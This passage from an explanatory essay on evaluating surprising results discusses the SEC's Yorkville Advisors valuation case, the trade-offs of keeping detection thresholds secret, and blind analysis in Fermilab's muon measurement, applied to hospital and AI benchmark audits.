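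A case against Yorkville Advisors shows how badly this can turn out. In October 2012 the SEC charged the firm and two executives with overvaluing their funds, and an official said that the software had drawn attention to them (SEC, 2012). According to SEC Actions' *SEC Asset Valuation Claims Rejected on Summary Judgment*, a judge rejected nearly all the claims in March 2018. The dispute had narrowed to 15 of the firm's 265 investments. Those 15 were hard to value because they rarely traded, and the judge wrote that reviews of the valuations "never showed any evidence of fraud or deceit". According to the SEC's *Parties Stipulate to Dismiss Remaining Claims* (2018), both sides agreed to drop the rest of the case that May, more than five years after it began.

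The software may still have been right to flag Yorkville. A strange result is a good reason to ask questions, but the SEC needed separate evidence that somebody had lied. An organization that presumes guilt whenever a success is surprising will make its best staff resent being checked, and perhaps teach them to report less surprising results. Choosing whom to check by lottery avoids some of this, because being picked doesn't imply suspicion.

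Deciding how much to reveal about the test is similarly difficult. If the SEC had kept to a published threshold of 3 per cent, a dishonest manager could have evaded it by reporting 2.9. The SEC moved to a broader test and kept the details secret, which made it harder to evade. *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do*, an article from the accounting firm Marcum, complained that "aberrational" remained undefined, which left honest managers unsure what would attract attention.

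### Checking before the result is known

Scientists can check welcome and unwelcome results equally hard by doing the checking before they know which they have. In *blind analysis*, researchers hide the result from themselves until they have settled their methods and looked for errors, which guards against motivated scepticism.

Physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, without being able to see their result as they worked. Two people outside the team set the experiment's main clock to a speed that they kept secret. Without that number, the researchers couldn't calculate a final result, so they couldn't tell whether a correction moved the result towards the value they expected. They opened the envelope containing the number in February 2021, after agreeing that their analysis was finished.

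The hospital's analysts could borrow the idea by removing the clinics' names from the records and deciding how to treat a refused appointment before they calculated any percentages. Auditors of AI benchmarks could give engineers a random mixture of passing and failing fixes without revealing which had passed. The engineers would then have no reason to check one kind harder than the other, and the audit could find both incorrect fixes that had passed and correct fixes that had failed.

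Blinding helps a team check welcome and unwelcome results more evenly, but the checks can still miss errors. If the whole team has overlooked a fault in its equipment, the fault will still be there when they see the result. Some errors also become obvious only at that point, so the team has to agree in advance what it will do if the answer looks impossible. A hospital board sees its clinics' figures every quarter, so in practice it could blind only its auditors.
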